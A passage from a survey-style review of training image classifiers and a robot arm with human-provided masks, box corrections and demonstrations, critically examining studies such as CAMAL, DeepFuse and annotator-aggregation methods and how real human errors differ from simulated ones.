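| One annotator's mark, picked at random | 86.4 | 91.2 | 66.8 | 68.7 |
| Average loss over all marks | 88.9 | 93.1 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Area that at least half of annotators marked | 88.8 | 93.1 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| RES-G | 89.9 | 93.8 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| MAGI | 90.0 | 93.9 | 69.0 | 71.6 |

Every way of combining the marks beat training on labels alone, and a simple consensus gave most of the improvement in accuracy on the pancreas scans. MAGI's lead over RES-G on those scans was less than one scan out of about 280. On the lung scans, MAGI found more of the nodules (78.7% recall against 71.5%), but RES-G had a slightly higher AUC. Modelling each annotator separately therefore added little to a loss that tolerates errors regardless of who made them.

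The results may also vary a lot between runs. An older method, GRADIA, has exactly the same scores as the consensus method on the lung scans, so the two are apparently the same procedure. But on the pancreas scans, GRADIA reached only 83.1%, almost six points below the consensus method and two points below training on labels alone.

### Accurate masks and poor ones

One study outside medicine did test its models on data that differed from the training data, according to Faruqui and Dubey. *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023) added the regions that people found important to the training loss of detectors for computer-generated faces, and reported better detection.

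*CAMAL* compares good masks with poor ones, using breast ultrasound scans with outlined lesions, photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and photographs of 102 kinds of flowers. Its guidance loss is the average attribution outside the mask minus the average inside. Unlike the loss for the chest X-rays, this one rewards a model for spreading attribution across the whole mask. If the mask has four cells and the model gives full attribution to one, the average inside is 0.25. Giving full attribution to all four raises it to 1. The paper's justification is that a model should use the whole object rather than depend on one part. This argument works for exact outlines but would not work for boxes, which also include background.

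The poor masks came from CLIP, the image-and-caption model that Petryk and colleagues used to locate birds. On the pets and flowers, CLIP's regions were often fragmented or covered the background. The table shows results in percent, averaged over six networks.

| Guidance | Lesions, overlap | Lesions, accuracy | Pets, overlap | Pets, accuracy | Flowers, overlap | Flowers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
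| None | 7.6 | 80.0 | 7.9 | 83.3 | 5.6 | 93.6 |
| CLIP regions | 2.5 | 83.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 9.8 | 94.7 |
| Dataset masks | 38.0 | 85.5 | 72.8 | 85.7 | 73.0 | 95.2 |

With accurate masks, overlap rose to between five and thirteen times its unguided level, and accuracy rose by two to six points. The CLIP regions made overlap worse on lesions and pets, but accuracy still improved. On the ultrasound scans, they gave about two thirds of the gain from accurate masks. As in visual question answering, much of that gain may therefore come from the extra term in the loss rather than from where the masks lie. *CAMAL* does not include a test with random masks, which could settle this.

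The results also differed between networks, which the averages don't show. Accurate masks beat CLIP regions in nine of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, mostly with the networks that were least accurate to begin with. The strongest network, MaxViT, gained almost nothing from either.

The maps seem to have become more faithful. When the researchers removed pixels in order of attribution, confidence fell faster in the mask-guided models than in unguided ones, and it recovered faster when the researchers put the pixels back. The differences were moderate, at 13.6% and 6.4% of the area under the confidence curve. In four small tasks from the video game Doom, masks again improved the overlap, but the rise in the players' scores was not statistically reliable.

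### Correcting a model's maps by hand

In interactive training, people respond to what a model has highlighted, whereas radiologists who draw boxes for a public collection never see the model. In 2007 and 2009, Stumpf and colleagues studied how people reacted to explanations based on rules, keywords and similar examples. Teso and colleagues report that people had no difficulty giving large amounts of feedback when they could choose its form. This shows that people are willing to give feedback, which matters for the cost of collecting it, but not that their feedback is accurate. EluciDebug, the email sorter with adjustable word weights, helped its users understand the system and adapt it faster.

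Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 12 people with experience of building image classifiers to repair a faulty one. The model classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. They had created a shortcut by adding a green star to a third of the training photographs of men. In the validation and test photographs, every woman had a star and no man did. The model was 47.6% accurate on the test set.

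The participants used a program called DeepFuse on the 500 validation photographs. An object detector listed what the attribution maps covered, such as people or bicycles, and suggested which maps were unreasonable. It also proposed new outlines, which participants could accept or redraw. The whole task took them 25 minutes on average. Overnight, the researchers retrained one model per participant with the RES-G loss and also retrained the original model without corrected maps.

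| Model | Accuracy, % | Overlap between map and person | Maps rated reasonable, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6 | 0.12 | 51.8 |
| Retrained without corrected maps | 79.0 | 0.26 | 79.4 |
| Retrained with corrected maps, average | 83.0 | 0.39 | 89.6 |

Retraining without the corrections added 31 points of accuracy, and the corrections added four more. The choice of retraining images may explain this difference. Sun and colleagues do not say exactly which images they used, but the corrected maps belonged to the validation set, where a star always meant a woman. If they retrained on those images, a model could score well on the test by learning the new meaning of the star. The test would then no longer be shifted relative to the training data, and it would understate the value of looking at the person.

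All 12 corrected models beat the one without corrections. The reported significance test compares two groups of 12, but the second group appears to be the model without corrections counted 12 times, so the test doesn't account for how much that model would vary between training runs. The researchers also didn't train a model on the detector's outlines alone, so most of the benefit may have come from the detector rather than the people.

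Participants liked the method and rated its promise for future models at 6.4 out of 7. But half said that deciding where a model should look was subjective, and they wanted firmer criteria. Five said the method would be hard to use on larger collections. In interviews before the system existed, an engineer had warned that people would not adopt such a tool if it took more effort than their current checks.

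### Moving boxes on blurred faces

How well a model has done so far may influence the people who correct it. An experiment by Nourani and colleagues suggested that people who see a model succeed at first come to rely on it too much. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this on a larger scale, with 713 people recruited online.

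Each participant saw heavily blurred photographs of a face with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had used, though no classifier existed. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place, but could not resize it. In the first experiment, 60% of the 40 boxes were right in every group. Most of the errors came early for one group and late for another, and they were spread evenly for a third. The researchers measured how much of the face the final box covered.

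Order made almost no difference, with average coverage of 75% to 76% in all three groups. On difficult images with a wrong box, people who had seen many early errors had 19% overlap with the model's box, compared with 24% in the other groups. This is a small sign that early failures made people more sceptical. In the second experiment, participants believed that the model had been updated between two sessions, and its earlier performance did not change how much they agreed with it afterwards. Trust ratings did not differ between groups in either experiment.

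The difficulty of the image mattered much more. In the first experiment, coverage was 88% on easy images and 62% on hard ones. Participants also introduced errors into explanations that had been right. When a hard image began with a perfect box, their changes left it covering only 67% of the face on average, compared with 92% for easy images that began with a perfect box.

They also covered less of the face when the model's box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%). Much of this gap may reflect clumsiness rather than deference to the model, because people had to aim when dragging a box but not when confirming a perfect one. Overlap with the wrong boxes is a better indication of deference. Half of those boxes missed the face and half covered a quarter of it, so a person who corrected every box perfectly would still overlap them by 12.5% on average. The actual overlap was 14% on easy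 images and 22% on hard ones. People may have relied on the model a little on the hard images, though the difference between easy and hard images could be chance.

### Naming what the robot misunderstood

A person who demonstrates a task also gives feedback about features, but only implicitly. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been busy keeping the mug upright. An unmarked part of an image is ambiguous in the same way.

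Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent the two possibilities with separate numbers. Let $\phi_i(\tau)$ be the value of feature $i$ over a movement $\tau$, $\theta_i$ how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ how consistently the person attended to it. The probability of demonstrating the movement is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

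If $\beta_i$ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about $\theta_i$. The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them, and asks the person for new demonstrations with those features in mind. For the new demonstrations, it sets $\beta_i$ high for those features and low for the rest.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. All twelve knew these aims. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two misunderstood features under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task as it had learned it so far, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when its diagnosis is wrong.

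When the robot named the feature, the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, they made it worse, by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. The difference is statistically significant but small, and came largely from the weighting. When Merker and colleagues gave all demonstrations equal weight, the reward became worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When they weighted the demonstrations in all three conditions as if people had known the feature, the conditions no longer differed significantly.

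Participants nearly always reported concentrating on the feature when the robot named it, but often picked the wrong one when they had only watched the robot. Naming a feature also made them less careful about the others, so a method that treated the new demonstrations as equally reliable on every feature would learn from this less careful behaviour. Participants found none of the conditions significantly more tiring. Five preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

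### How human errors differ from simulated ones

The usual simulations enlarge every box by the same percentage or move clicks in random directions, but human errors are less even. In the face experiment, they depended heavily on the image, which limits how much extra annotators can help. If three people each make independent errors 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, as with the three labelling rules. If each person is instead wrong on 10% of easy images and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both, the individual error rate is still 30%, but the majority is wrong 26.4% of the time. The majority's error rate falls to 2.8% on easy images but stays at 50% on hard ones.

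A random shift applied equally to every image also ignores the possibility that annotators may make more errors on some images than on others. Systems such as CAIPI ask people about examples the model is uncertain about. If those examples are also hard for people, the feedback will be worse than an average error rate suggests.

Annotators' habits also make errors systematic. Enlarging every box by the same amount imitates one annotator who draws generous boxes fairly well, but a dataset usually mixes generous and cautious annotators. The random boundary errors that Zhang and colleagues added to the radiologists' marks do not reproduce such habits. In the robot study, the request itself caused the systematic errors, because people took care over the named feature at the expense of the others. Merker and colleagues' own simulations exaggerated this effect by making the simulated teacher ignore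 the other features completely. Gaze has a similar bias, since the operators in GazeAct did not look at everything that mattered to the task.

Software that proposes marks can lead many people to make the same error. If DeepFuse's detector leaves a hat out of its outline of a person and all 12 participants accept the outline, their agreement is not evidence that the hat should be left out. The face experiment suggests that people reject clearly misplaced boxes, but it could not test how they respond to a box of the wrong size, which is a subtler and probably more common fault.

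Teso and colleagues recommend that interactive systems always act on feedback, because users who feel ignored may stop giving it. This recommendation is hard to follow for methods that handle errors by giving some annotators little weight or by tolerating some disagreement. Teso and colleagues also note that many studies of interactive training simulate the users. None of these studies directly compared a model trained on people's actual mistakes with one trained on simulated mistakes of the same size. Pesenti and colleagues recorded thousands of real corrections, but had no model to train on them.
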